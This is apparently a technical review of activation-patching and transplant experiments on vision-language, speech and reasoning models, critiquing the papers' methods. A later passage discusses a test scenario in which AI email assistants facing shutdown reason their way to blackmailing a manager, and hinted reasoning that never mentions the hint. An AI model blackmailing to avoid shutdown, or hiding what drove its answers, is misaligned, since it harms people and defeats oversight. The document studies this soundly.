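A vision-language model is a language model with an image encoder attached. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) describe one such model, LLaVA-1.5, in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. It divides a square image into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 small squares. (Researchers call these squares patches, but the name is unrelated to activation patching.) The encoder, itself a transformer, turns each square into a vector, and an adapter network converts this vector into a form the language model can use. The language model then receives 576 visual tokens, followed by the tokens of the question.

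Other models use more tokens. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) studies InternVL-3.5, which cuts a large image into tiles and adds a small version of the whole image. The tiles and the small version each become 256 tokens, so an image with six tiles takes up 1,792 tokens.

Attention in the encoder runs in both directions, so a visual token can hold information from any part of the image before the language model's first layer. The question's tokens come after the image, so they can pick up visual information too.

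### A blue banana

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used pictures of familiar objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana, and asked the models what colour the object was. A model that relies on its knowledge of bananas may answer "yellow". To choose a layer for patching, they converted the last token's state at each layer into logits, as if the model stopped there. They then looked for the crossover, the first layer where the logit for "blue" rises above the logit for "yellow" and stays above it.

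For 100 colour items per model, they copied states from a run on the normal yellow banana into a run on the blue one. A flip means the answer changed from "blue" to "yellow". Patching only the last token flipped 0% to 1% of answers and left 90% to 98% of outputs unchanged. The table gives the flips for larger sets of positions, with the models ordered by average crossover depth.

| Model | Crossover depth | Flips, all positions | Flips, image tokens | Flips, text tokens | Image tokens' share of the full effect |
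|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus | 36% | 82% | 83% | 0% | 101% |
| InternVL2-26B | 37% | 72% | 72% | 2% | 100% |
| LLaVA-Next | 40% | 60% | 58% | 0% | 97% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42% | 78% | 77% | 1% | 99% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 52% | 73% | 73% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 57% | 84% | 84% | 0% | 100% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 60% | 68% | 67% | 0% | 99% |
| InternVL2-8B | 66% | 63% | 51% | 1% | 81% |
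| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71% | 82% | 57% | 0% | 70% |

### Why patching every position has to work

As in text-only models, everything after a given layer depends on the input only through the residual stream at that layer. Replacing the vectors at every position must therefore produce exactly the output for the yellow banana, even in an untrained model. For example, patching all positions before the first layer is the same as showing the model the other picture. This holds no matter how many tokens carry the colour, so we can't tell from the result whether the colour is spread out.

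*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) confirms this numerically in a small language model, SmolLM2-135M. The experiment copied all the states from a question about Australia's capital into a question about the language of France. At each of the 30 layers, the output probabilities matched the source run's exactly, and the model answered "Canberra". For this reason, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* patches the residual stream only at the last token before the model's choice, rather than at every position.

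The guarantee fails if the image enters the model again after the patched layer. Llama-3.2-Vision receives image information through separate cross-attention layers, according to *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026). According to *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-VL, a successor to the Qwen models in the table, also adds visual features to the outputs of its first three language-model layers. Replacing its whole residual stream therefore reproduces the source run only after those layers.

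The first column of flips in the table therefore roughly measures how often a model ordinarily answers "blue" for the blue banana and "yellow" for the yellow one. It falls short of 100% mainly because the models did not always name the altered colour before patching. For items where the model did, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues report a flip rate of 79% to 94%. The two rates imply that the unpatched models named the altered colour in roughly 73% to 91% of items.

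For the remaining failures, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues mention switches to a third answer and suggest there may be some redundancy across layers. But within a single pass, earlier layers can't bring back "blue", because later layers read only the patched states. Some models may not answer "yellow" even for the normal picture.

Answers longer than one token could also cause failures. Each new token passes through all the layers, and below the patched layer it attends to states that still come from the blue banana. The paper does not specify whether the patch stays active while the model generates its answer. Comparing each patched answer with the model's answer to the normal picture would show whether the patch worked as intended, since the first token should always match.

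None of the 900 patched runs flipped from "yellow" to "blue", which Nooralahzadeh and colleagues take as evidence of a one-way causal effect. But all the inserted states came from pictures with normal colours, so nothing in the experiment pushed the answer towards "blue".

### What the partial patches show

Patching only the image tokens is more informative, but how informative depends on the layer. Before the first layer, the question's tokens are identical in both runs, so replacing the image tokens must also reproduce the source run. In later layers, the question's tokens may already contain some information about the colour, which an image-only patch doesn't replace. The image tokens' share of the effect therefore starts at 100% and falls as information moves into the text.

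*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) proves a related result for prompts that differ only at certain positions. If a researcher replaces what attention reads from those positions in every layer, the model must again give the source run's answer. A test of image tokens is therefore informative only if it makes this replacement in some layers but not all.

In seven of the nine models, the image tokens kept at least 97% of the full effect, so the question's tokens had evidently taken over little of the colour information by the patched layer. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues attribute the lower shares in Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B to architecture, and note that the larger versions of both models reach 100%. But these two models also have the deepest crossovers, and the crossover comes earlier in their larger versions. The difference may therefore come from where they patched rather than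 from model size or design. Patching all the models at several matched depths would separate these explanations.

In Qwen2-VL-7B, patching the text tokens flipped no answers, patching the image tokens flipped 57 of 100, and patching both flipped 82. So about 25 items flipped only when both groups were patched. The colour information may have been redundant, with either group able to preserve the answer "blue", or additive, with each group's contribution too small to flip the answer by itself. The logit differences would help distinguish these cases.

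The answer "yellow" is also ambiguous, because it is both the colour in the source picture and the model's best guess without a picture. An image-only flip shows that the patch removed the blue, but not that it transferred any yellow. Copying states from a green banana would be a better test.

Whether last-token patching works also depends on the layer. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2-VL-7B for the colour of one of three squares, identified by its position relative to another. They patched the last token with states from a source run that used a picture with different colours and a question about a different direction. This had no effect up to layer 19. From layer 20 to 22, the model named the colour of the square in the original picture that was in the same place as the source run's answer. From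 layer 23 on, it gave the colour from the source picture.

In their illustrated examples, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched the same model at layer 18. If the model processes bananas the way it processes coloured squares, the last token had not yet received the answer by that layer, but a patch five layers later could have worked. Their result therefore resembles the relays in text models.

Neo and colleagues blocked the last token in LLaVA-1.5 from attending to an object's tokens and their immediate neighbours in all layers. The model kept 67% of its performance on questions about the object, which suggests that the last token often receives information about the object through other tokens.

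### The whole image or only the object

Replacing all image tokens can't show whether the colour is spread over the whole picture or confined to the banana. Du and colleagues recoloured one object in a photograph from red to blue, then replaced the visual features only at the tokens overlapping a box around the object. In Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B, replacing them at the language model's input changed 65% to 74% of the answers about the object's colour. Much of the usable colour information therefore lies in the object's region, though the tokens there can also contain information from elsewhere in the image.

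The effect also depends on where the features enter the model. In Qwen3-VL, replacing only the features added in later layers changed none of these answers. In DeepStack, the model that first used this design, replacing the later features changed 63% of answers, while replacing those at the input changed only 5%. Patching only the input tokens of that model would miss most of the effect.

Neo and colleagues replaced visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 with an average visual token, which removes information instead of transferring it. They chose pictures in which an object covered about 2% to 4% of the area, and asked questions such as "What is on the bed?"

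| Tokens replaced | Average number | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| The object's tokens | 12.6 | 33% |
| The object's tokens and their immediate neighbours | 33.4 | 87% |
| The same, with a second ring of neighbours | 60 | 92% |
| Tokens ranked highest by a gradient method | 40 | 50% |
| Random tokens | 40 | 0% |
| Random tokens | 250 | 17% |

An object's identity is therefore fairly local, but not confined to the squares of the image that show it. Replacing the right 6% or so of the image tokens eliminated most of the correct answers, while replacing a random 43% did much less damage.

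The information also seems to be redundant within an object. Schaumlöffel and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to list the objects in a picture. Replacing an object's tokens, on average 8% of the image, reduced the share of objects it named from 58% to 19%. Replacing a random 48% of all tokens reduced it only to 55%, although this would usually remove about half of each object's tokens. Patching an object's tokens one at a time would therefore probably have almost no effect, even though replacing them all together has a large one.

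*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) found similar evidence in conflicts between a picture and a model's knowledge, such as the blue banana. It removed the image tokens that received the most attention from heads favouring the picture over the model's knowledge. In LLaVA-NeXT, removing the top 10% to 30% made the model answer from its knowledge much more often, while removing random tokens had little effect.

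Information about spatial relations is less local. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B how two objects were arranged and where each one was. Replacing one object's tokens reduced the success rate for drawing a box around that object from 85% to 20%, but accuracy on the arrangement fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%. LLaVA-1.5-7B also showed almost no drop on arrangements, but it scored only about 25% on four-way questions before the intervention, which is chance level.

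Cui and colleagues explain how such information can survive. They trained probes to read an object's place in the layout from its own tokens, and the same probes also worked on strips of the surrounding background aligned with the object. Amplifying this layout information across all image tokens corrected up to 55% of the models' earlier mistakes on natural photographs, but that figure combines the contributions of the background and the objects. Information about spatial layout is therefore present well beyond the object, while the experiments with smaller regions suggest that most image tokens contribute little information about colour.

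### Counting shapes

Image models without a language part show even more clearly how a token's role changes between layers. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a twelve-layer vision transformer to count up to ten shapes on a grid. The model answers from an extra token, CLS, which collects information from the whole image. In the main example, one image contains shapes A and B, and the other only A. Copying states between the two runs could change the model's count from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1, depending on the direction.

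| Token patched | Layers where patching changed the count |
|---|---|
| B's token, exchanged with the empty square at the same place | Early |
| A's token, although A is in both pictures | Middle |
| The CLS token | Final |

Copying A's token adds no shape to the picture, so by the middle layers that token must contain information about the rest of the image. Results with more shapes suggest that several tokens each hold part of this information. In one example, the source picture had a rectangle and three squares, and the other picture had only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's states raised the count from 1 to 2 in layers 6 to 8. Copying one square as well raised it to 3 in layers 6 and 7, but even copying two squares never raised it to 4. But in a similar example with three shapes, copying a square along with the rectangle raised the count no further than copying the rectangle alone.

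Huang and Chang also trained probes to read the count. By the middle layers, the probes could read it from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy, even though patching that token there had no effect. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing to the CLS token at this stage, which would let later layers override a patch. Probes on the object tokens reached 90% accuracy only in the final layers. By then the model had already used what it needed from those tokens, and patching them no longer changed the answer.

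Patching object tokens in the middle layers had a strong effect even though probe accuracy there was low. The probe had to identify the exact number of shapes, from one to ten, whereas the main patching test only compared the logits for 1 and 2. A token that roughly indicates "more than one" could therefore have a strong effect when patched, even if a probe could not read the exact number from it. The evidence comes from one small model and 20 pairs of artificial pictures, so the exact layers may differ in other models.

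### Tone of voice at the answer position

Patching one position can work in models that take speech as input. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) studied four models that turn a recording into a sequence of audio tokens. They paired recordings that had the same or nearly the same words but a different tone, such as a question and a statement, or a neutral and an angry voice. They then copied the state at the answer position, the last position of the prompt, from one recording's run into the other's. In every model and contrast they tested, the log-odds moved towards the source recording's tone, whichever recording in the pair was the source.

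They chose the layer where the tone was easiest to read from the answer position. That layer was late in every model, such as layer 26 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Omni. In the two models where they repeated the test at layer 1, patching the same position had no effect. The contrast with the blue banana may therefore come from the choice of layer rather than from a difference between sound and images. The measures also differ, and log-odds can reveal shifts that are too small to flip an answer.

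For the same two models, Peng and Nuchged also patched all positions at the late layer. The table shows some of the resulting changes in log-odds. In each cell, the first number is for patching towards "question", "angry" or "happy", and the second is for patching in the opposite direction.

| Model and contrast | Answer position only | All positions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, question or statement | +1.15 / −1.15 | +1.15 / −0.18 |
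| Qwen2.5-Omni, neutral or angry | +3.37 / −3.38 | +3.23 / −1.20 |
| Phi-4, question or statement | +1.69 / −1.80 | +3.19 / +1.65 |
| Phi-4, happy or sad | +1.00 / −1.08 | −0.10 / −2.89 |

Peng and Nuchged consider such inconsistent shifts normal when many states change at once, and take them as further evidence that the answer position is decisive. But a complete replacement should not produce them. If the log-odds are $m_A$ for recording A and $m_B$ for recording B, copying every state from A into B must change B's log-odds by $m_A - m_B$, and the reverse patch must change A's by $m_B - m_A$. The two average shifts over the same pairs must therefore have the same size and opposite signs, so +3.19 and +1.65 can't both come from complete replacements.

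A likely cause is misalignment. Recordings of different lengths produce different numbers of tokens, so copying states by position could put an audio token's state at the answer position. If so, the inconsistent shifts are not evidence of where the model stores the tone. The answer position's recovery, which measures how much of the effect it carries, is its shift divided by the full gap, $m_A - m_B$. The unpatched runs already give this gap, so no full-sequence patch is necessary.

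## Chains of thought: causes that build up over a written argument

Copying states by position already goes wrong when two recordings have different lengths, and written reasoning makes the problem worse. Many language models do better on hard questions if they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Three kinds of patching experiment on these chains seem to disagree. Patching one attention head does almost nothing, patching one token's state can turn a wrong answer into a right one, and a biased argument gains influence gradually over many sentences. Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments differ in what the model can do after the patch.

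### Why written reasoning is hard to patch

Most of the earlier experiments used pairs of prompts that had the same length and differed in one detail. A run with reasoning has perhaps a hundred more tokens between the question and the answer than a run without it, and the shorter run has no positions where the states of those extra tokens could be patched in. Two runs that both contain reasoning rarely match token for token either, because the model may write "16 − 3 = 13" in one and "she has 13 eggs left" in the other.

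A patch can also change the text generated after it. A model generates one token at a time, usually by sampling from its predicted probabilities, and each new token becomes part of its input. If a patch at token 20 changes token 21, every later token can change too. The effect on the answer then combines the influence of the patched state with that of the new text.

Information in a chain of thought can reach the answer through the written words and through the hidden states at earlier tokens, which the model can access through attention and which may contain more than the words do. Patching these states while holding the text fixed isolates the hidden route. Replacing the text and letting the model recompute its states tests what the words can convey.

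Sampling adds noise as well. The same prompt can lead to different answers, so the experimenter has to estimate the probability of an answer from repeated runs. With 100 runs and a true probability of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points.

### Many reasoning tokens, one answer position

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) studies Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small 24-layer model, on 32 arithmetic word problems. In the clean run, the prompt contains an example with worked reasoning, and the model writes its own reasoning before it answers. In the corrupted run, the example gives only an answer, and the model has to answer at once. In both runs the answer follows the words "The answer is", so the runs have one position in common.

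They used this position as the target for every patch. For each token of the written reasoning, they took each attention head's output and inserted it at the answer position of the run without reasoning, one head at a time. The model has 336 heads, so 50 tokens of reasoning require 16,800 passes. Results for individual tokens were noisy, so they grouped the tokens by part of speech, such as nouns, verbs and numbers, and averaged each head's effect within each group.

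One of their two metrics compares the model's whole prediction for the first answer token with the prediction in the reasoning run. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two probability distributions and $A$ is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,A)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log ratio of two distributions' probabilities. The JSD is 0 for identical predictions and about 0.693 for predictions with no overlap. The other metric, the margin recovery ratio, is the usual recovery formula with a margin in place of the logit difference between two fixed answers. The margin is the logit of the right token minus the highest logit of any other token.

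Patching any single head did not noticeably change the output. Dura and colleagues then chose the three most effective heads for each part of speech, merged the lists, and patched the resulting set of about 12 heads in one pass. They made this selection separately for each question and metric.

| Source of the patched head outputs | Divergence from the reasoning run | Margin recovery |
|---|---|---|
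| No patch | 0.387 | 0% |
| Reasoning about the same question | 0.242 | 17.8% |
| Reasoning about a different question | 0.259 | 9.6% |
| Random vectors | 0.402 | −0.3% |

The joint patch lowered the divergence by 38%, but it recovered less than a fifth of the margin. Patching in activations from reasoning about a different question produced 88% of that reduction and 54% of the margin recovery. Most of the change in the prediction therefore doesn't depend on working out this particular problem. Dura and colleagues take this as evidence of reusable signals that support reasoning. But the two prompts also contain different example questions, so some of the transferred signal could come from the example or the style of the prompt.

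Results for single questions varied widely. In a problem about floor tiles, the joint patch chosen by divergence raised the probability of the right first token from 7.3% to 57.5%. In a problem about seats on a Ferris wheel, it lowered that probability from 42.9% to 5.1%, although the model's written reasoning had reached the right answer. Patching in head outputs from the tile problem instead raised the Ferris wheel probability to 56.7%.

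The selection step probably inflates the averages. Dura and colleagues ranked hundreds of heads by their effect on a question, then reported the effect of the best ones on the same question with the same metric. Some head outputs from an unrelated problem will favour the right digit by chance, and this ranking selects them. The random control was ranked similarly, but each head had only one random vector, while it had one real output for each part of speech and so more chances to score well by luck. Choosing the heads on some questions and testing them on others would remove the problem.

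A closer match to the reasoning run is also not always an improvement, because the model answered 65.6% of the questions correctly with written reasoning. On the rest, a lower divergence means the prediction is closer to that of a run that ended in a wrong answer.

### Spread over heads or over tokens

Dura and colleagues conclude from the weak single-head effects that many components carry the reasoning together. This may be true of heads, but the weak effects imply little about tokens. Several heads might have written all the necessary information to a single token, and patching one of those heads would still have little effect. Their joint patch mixes heads from different tokens, so it can't distinguish spread over heads from spread over positions. Patching the same heads at one token, then two, then ten would test for spread over positions, and could also help distinguish additive from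 threshold spread.

Another limitation of the many-to-one design is that it tests what the answer position can use rather than what it normally reads. In a normal reasoning run, the answer position reads earlier tokens through attention and never receives, as its own head output, what a head produced, say, fifty tokens earlier. The patch gives it exactly that. A head's output at an equals sign may also contain information the head has just collected from other tokens, so a strong effect from equals signs would not mean that the model stores the result there.

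To test whether the model needs the selected heads, Dura and colleagues set those heads' outputs to zero while the model wrote its reasoning. Accuracy fell from 21 of 32 questions to 0 with the heads chosen by divergence, to 12 with randomly chosen heads, and to 4 with heads ranked by their response to random vectors. The random-vector ranking is the more demanding comparison, and its result differs by only four questions. When the model answered without reasoning, zeroing the heads from that ranking did more damage than zeroing the heads chosen for reasoning, leaving 2 correct answers instead of 4.

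The damaged texts suggest a broad failure. In the tile problem, the model repeated "2 feet * 12 feet = 24 feet" and never reached an answer. In a problem about nails and planks, it wrote about dividing 24 planks among six friends, taking both numbers and the friends from the worked example. Dura and colleagues therefore describe the heads as supporting several functions, including keeping the example separate from the question and finishing with an answer.

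### Moving sentences instead of states

Patching text avoids the problem of matching positions, because a model can continue from any text. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used this to trace how a hint affects a chain of thought that never mentions it. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong option, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose one chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

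They then cut this text off after its first $i$ sentences, placed the fragment after the same question without the hint, and let the model continue 100 times. Repeating this for every $i$ gives a curve of how often the model reaches the hinted answer after each additional sentence. Macar and colleagues call the method transplant resampling and compare it to activation patching.

The hint's effect usually built up gradually over many sentences, without a spike at any one of them. The model without the hint did not immediately reject the transplanted reasoning, so the individual steps cannot have been obviously wrong. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often in texts written with the hint.

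A rising curve is not in itself evidence of the hint's influence, because of how they chose the texts. Let $p_i$ be the probability of the hinted answer after $i$ sentences. If the model samples the next sentence from the same prompt, $p_{i+1}$ is sometimes higher and sometimes lower, but it equals $p_i$ on average. Among only those texts that end in the hinted answer, the average is instead

$$E[p_{i+1} \mid \text{hinted answer}] = p_i + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_{i+1})}{p_i}$$

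Suppose the probability of the hinted answer is 50%, and the next sentence moves it to 70% or 30% with equal chance. Texts where it rises to 70% are more likely to end in the hinted answer, so they make up 70% of the texts selected for ending that way, and the average probability in the selected texts after the sentence is 58%. The curve would rise in these texts even if nobody had given a hint. A useful control would be to transplant reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint, and see how much its curve differs.

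This selection effect can explain why a curve rises, but it doesn't determine whether the rise is smooth or sudden, so the finding that most curves climb gradually is more reliable than conclusions about their height. With 100 continuations per point, the difference between two neighbouring points near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The experiment could therefore easily detect a single sentence that settles the answer, but it couldn't distinguish many small steps from several moderate ones.

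Each point on the curve comes from jointly patching all the sentences so far, so no point tests a late sentence without the earlier ones. If an early sentence made the rest of the argument inevitable, the curve would jump at that sentence and then stay flat, since the model would produce the remaining steps anyway. A gradual rise means that the model could still have reached a different answer from the hinted one later in the argument.

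### Where the probability jumps

Reasoning does not always build up this smoothly. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of curve for competition mathematics. They measured the probability of reaching the right answer from a partial solution, estimating each point from 128 continuations. Their main results come from six models, on problems that the model being tested solves only some of the time.

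The probability rose steadily in only 15% to 45% of correct solutions, depending on the model. Between 36% and 62% contained a sharp rise within a few tokens. Some of these rises came at recognizable insights, such as noticing that a problem is symmetric in two variables, and others came at steps that look trivial to a human reader. The probability could also fall sharply when the model started on an unproductive approach. In up to 20% of correct solutions, it stayed near zero until the very end, which Bachmann and colleagues mostly attribute to lucky guesses.

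They also prove that the average over correct solutions can never fall, because of the selection effect described above. The average therefore hides the drops in individual curves. It can also hide their jumps, since averaging many curves that each jump at a different point can produce a smooth line. Macar and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also plotting ten of their curves separately.

The tasks could explain the remaining difference. A mathematics problem may have one difficult step followed by routine ones, while a hint about a multiple-choice question can tilt many judgements without making any of them decisive. But the two studies also used different models, so running both tasks on the same model would be a better comparison.

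A flat stretch of such a curve can still contain necessary work. If a model always gets a long multiplication right, writing it out does not raise the probability of success, because the model would have written it correctly anyway. Bachmann and colleagues point out that the model may still be unable to skip the multiplication. The curve measures how much a passage adds to what the model would have produced by itself, not how much the final answer depends on the passage.

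### Sentences that come back

One way to measure a sentence's importance is to remove it, let the model continue with something different, and compare the resulting answers. But the model may make the same point two sentences later. Removing the sentence then has little effect, just as disabling an attention head has little effect when a backup head takes over.

Macar and colleagues handled this by removing the content again each time it reappeared. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of rounds of removal needed before its content stops reappearing. They then measured the sentence's importance as the KL divergence between the outcome distributions with and without that content. For the distribution without it, they used only continuations in which the content never reappeared.

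They applied this to a test scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that a manager plans to shut it down and is having an affair. They took 20 chains of thought from each of four models, choosing ones that led to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four rounds, and removing them had almost no effect on the outcome, with a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan had larger effects. All kinds of sentence had scored similarly on a simpler measure of importance that ignored later repetition.

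The stricter measure has its own selection problem. Continuations that never return to a plan may differ in other ways, for example because the model chose a harmless response early. Part of the difference in outcomes may come from that choice rather than from the absence of the sentence. The low importance of self-preservation sentences is also evidence only about the text because, as Macar and colleagues note, the model's internal representations may not match what it writes.

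Like noise added to activations, inserted text can give misleading results because the model may respond to its strangeness. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other contexts had almost no effect. The effects were much larger when they sampled many possible next sentences from the model and kept those with the intended meaning. With some kinds of sentence, blackmail disappeared entirely. An experiment with only handwritten edits would therefore underestimate how much the reasoning matters.

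### One hidden state that restarts the reasoning

Although these effects build up gradually, a single hidden state can have a surprisingly large effect. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,319 school mathematics problems. They copied the full residual stream state from one token of a written solution to the last token of a prompt that asked for only the final number, then let the model continue normally. They repeated this for every token of the reasoning and about half of the layers.

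| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with written reasoning | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Correct when told to give only the number | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Questions that at least one patch solved | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Success rate of patches in the worst layer | 18.2% | 24.4% |
| Success rate of patches in the best layer | 32.7% | 35.3% |

The high figures in the third row count the best result of a very large search. A solution of 150 tokens allows roughly 2,500 patches. If each had an independent 0.3% chance of producing the right number, at least one would succeed for 99.9% of questions. The success rates of 18% to 35% are more informative. They are well above LLaMA's accuracy without a patch and somewhat above Qwen's.

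The content of the copied state matters. When Mehrafarin and colleagues took successful patches in LLaMA and replaced each copied state with a random vector of the same length, only 20.7% of the patches still produced the right answer. But this control doesn't show what kind of content is responsible. A state could carry the solution, or it could make the model start reasoning in writing despite the instruction to give only a number.

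The texts that LLaMA wrote after the patch strongly support the second explanation. The model was right in 62.5% of cases when it wrote out full reasoning, 51.8% when it wrote only equations, and 10.8% when it gave only an answer. The last figure is barely more than the 8.7% without a patch. If the copied state had already contained the solution, it should also have helped when the model gave only an answer.

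The results by token type and position also suggest that the patch mainly switches written reasoning on. In LLaMA, patches from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time, compared with 19.2% for the results of calculations and 13.2% for the numbers that go into them. States from the first quarter of the reasoning worked better than later ones, although the model had written little of the solution by then. When the model had enough room to write, patching at the best single combination of position and layer in this quarter let it solve up to 80% of the questions, close to the 84.6% it reaches when it reasons normally.

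Mehrafarin and colleagues, however, conclude that hidden states contain information for solving the task even when the written solution is wrong, because all but six of LLaMA's 211 failures could be rescued by at least one patch. Many of these rescues look like second attempts at the problem. In one problem, Imma feeds three cats twice a day, and the original solution leaves out the number of cats. After a patch from the word "need", early in that solution, the model wrote a new calculation that included all three cats. The full question was still in its prompt, so the correction need not have come from the copied state.

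Patches from correct solutions succeeded more often than patches from incorrect ones. This could mean that correct solutions contain more usable information, but differences in question difficulty would produce the same pattern, since the model is more likely to solve easier questions on both attempts. Copying an early reasoning state from a different question would be a better control than a random vector. If that state worked equally well, the original patch could hardly be working by supplying the solution to the problem.

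### How the results fit together

The studies by Dura and Mehrafarin conflict less than they seem to. Dura and colleagues scored the next token, which avoided the problem of scoring whole responses but gave the patched model no chance to write anything. In Mehrafarin's comparable cases, where the model gave only an answer, a single state helped very little. Mehrafarin's patches also copied far more information, since a full residual stream state holds much more than the one head's output in Dura's single patches. Their cross-question result fits this account too, because states from an unrelated problem had most of the same effect on the prediction.

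Neither result rules out a gradual influence of the text. One state can be enough to start an argument whose conclusion still depends on many later sentences. In the hint experiment, the model was already reasoning in both conditions, and the hint changed its choices along the way. A single-state patch that restarts reasoning therefore affects a different part of the process than a hint that acts over twenty sentences.

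Text transplants can only detect influences that the words convey. In a separate analysis of how Qwen3-8B screens job applicants, Macar and colleagues estimated that the kinds of sentence in the reasoning accounted for 77.5% of the effect of a candidate's apparent ethnicity and gender. The rest may reflect wording that their categories were too coarse to capture, or influences that never reached the text. A text transplant would miss the latter.

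Combining the two methods could measure that missing part. A researcher could place the same chain of thought after a prompt with a hint and after a prompt with a neutral sentence of equal length, so that every reasoning token has a counterpart in the other run. They could then copy the hidden states at all the reasoning tokens from the hinted run into the neutral run and measure how much the answer changes. Because the reasoning text is identical, any effect would have to come from information that the states carry beyond the words. Repeating the patch for single sentences and for growing sets of sentences would show whether this influence is concentrated in a few sentences or spread across many.

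## Refusal, flattery and verse: behaviours spread over a long response

In a chain of thought, the causes of an answer can build up over many tokens, but the answer is short enough to measure with one logit difference. Other behaviours can't be measured at a single token. No single next word shows that a reply is in verse, and a reply that opens with praise can still turn critical. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) therefore score whole replies in *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*. Their method, Generative Causal Mediation, ranks attention heads by how much each one moves the model from one kind of reply towards another. They then intervene on the highest-ranked heads to change the model's behaviour.

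### Scoring two fixed replies

The method starts from two prompts that differ in one word, such as the instructions "Respond in prose" and "Respond in verse" before the same question. The model answers both with random sampling switched off, and the two replies then stay fixed. Let $p$ be the prose prompt, $r$ the prose reply and $r'$ the reply in verse. The researchers run the model on $p$, overwrite the output of one attention head $h$ with its output from the verse prompt, and compute

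$$s_h = \log P_h(r' \mid p) - \log P_h(r \mid p)$$

$P_h$ is the probability that the patched model assigns to a reply. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the reply's earlier tokens. The model scores fixed replies instead of generating them, so a patch cannot change the later text the way it can when the model generates a chain of thought.

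The alternative is to let the patched model write a response and have a person or a second model judge it. A 2025 workshop paper by the same team, *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, points out that these judgements are costly and give only coarse feedback on each intervention.

Some invented numbers show how the score works.

| Head patched | Log-probability of the verse reply | Log-probability of the prose reply | Score |
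|---|---|---|---|
| None | −310 | −150 | −160 |
| Head A | −298 | −153 | −145 |
| Head B | −330 | −170 | −160 |

Patching head A raises the score by 15. Patching head B makes both replies less likely by the same factor, so the subtraction cancels the effect and the score doesn't change. With head A patched, the model is still much more likely to write prose, but the odds of this poem against this piece of prose have risen by a factor of $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million. If both replies have 128 tokens and the effect is spread evenly, each pair of tokens adds only about 0.12 to the score, which changes the odds by 12%. A shift that small would rarely change the most likely next token, so a test of single tokens could easily miss head A.

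The score uses total log-probabilities without dividing by the number of tokens, so reply length matters. A longer reply usually has a lower log-probability because the sum has more terms. This does not affect how heads rank on one pair of prompts, since the unpatched difference is the same for all of them. But if the lengths differ, a patch that lowers every token's log-probability equally still changes the score. Suppose the contrasting reply is a refusal of 40 tokens, the original is a helpful answer of 128 tokens, and a patch lowers every token's log-probability by 0.1. The refusal loses 4 and the answer loses 12.8, so the score rises by 8.8 although the patch carried no information about refusing.

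Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report replies of about 128 tokens, which limits the problem if both replies in a pair are that long. But in their printed examples of steered text, the refusal and the poem are much shorter than the replies they replace. Dividing by length would help, though it would also dilute a behaviour that appears only in the first few tokens.

### Three behaviours, and what the pairs contrast

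The experiments cover three behaviours in three chat models, SOLAR-10.7B, OLMo-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B, with 50 pairs of prompts for each behaviour.

For refusal, the researchers wrote pairs of requests in which changing one word leads the model to refuse. For verse, they used the two instructions above with various open questions. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, each prompt contains a haiku, followed by either "I love this haiku" or "I hate this haiku" and a request for a critique. They aimed to make the model more critical when the user loves the poem.

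The haiku pairs do not cleanly isolate flattery. A model that criticizes a poem because the user hates it is also telling the user what they want to hear. The pairs differ in the user's opinion of the poem, so a patch may transfer a negative opinion instead of making the model more independent. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues say that the user's sentiment drives this task.

They ranked the heads in three ways. One was to patch each head separately, as described above. The second used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of all these patches from a gradient:

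$$\Delta s_h \approx (z'_h - z_h) \cdot \nabla_{z_h} s$$

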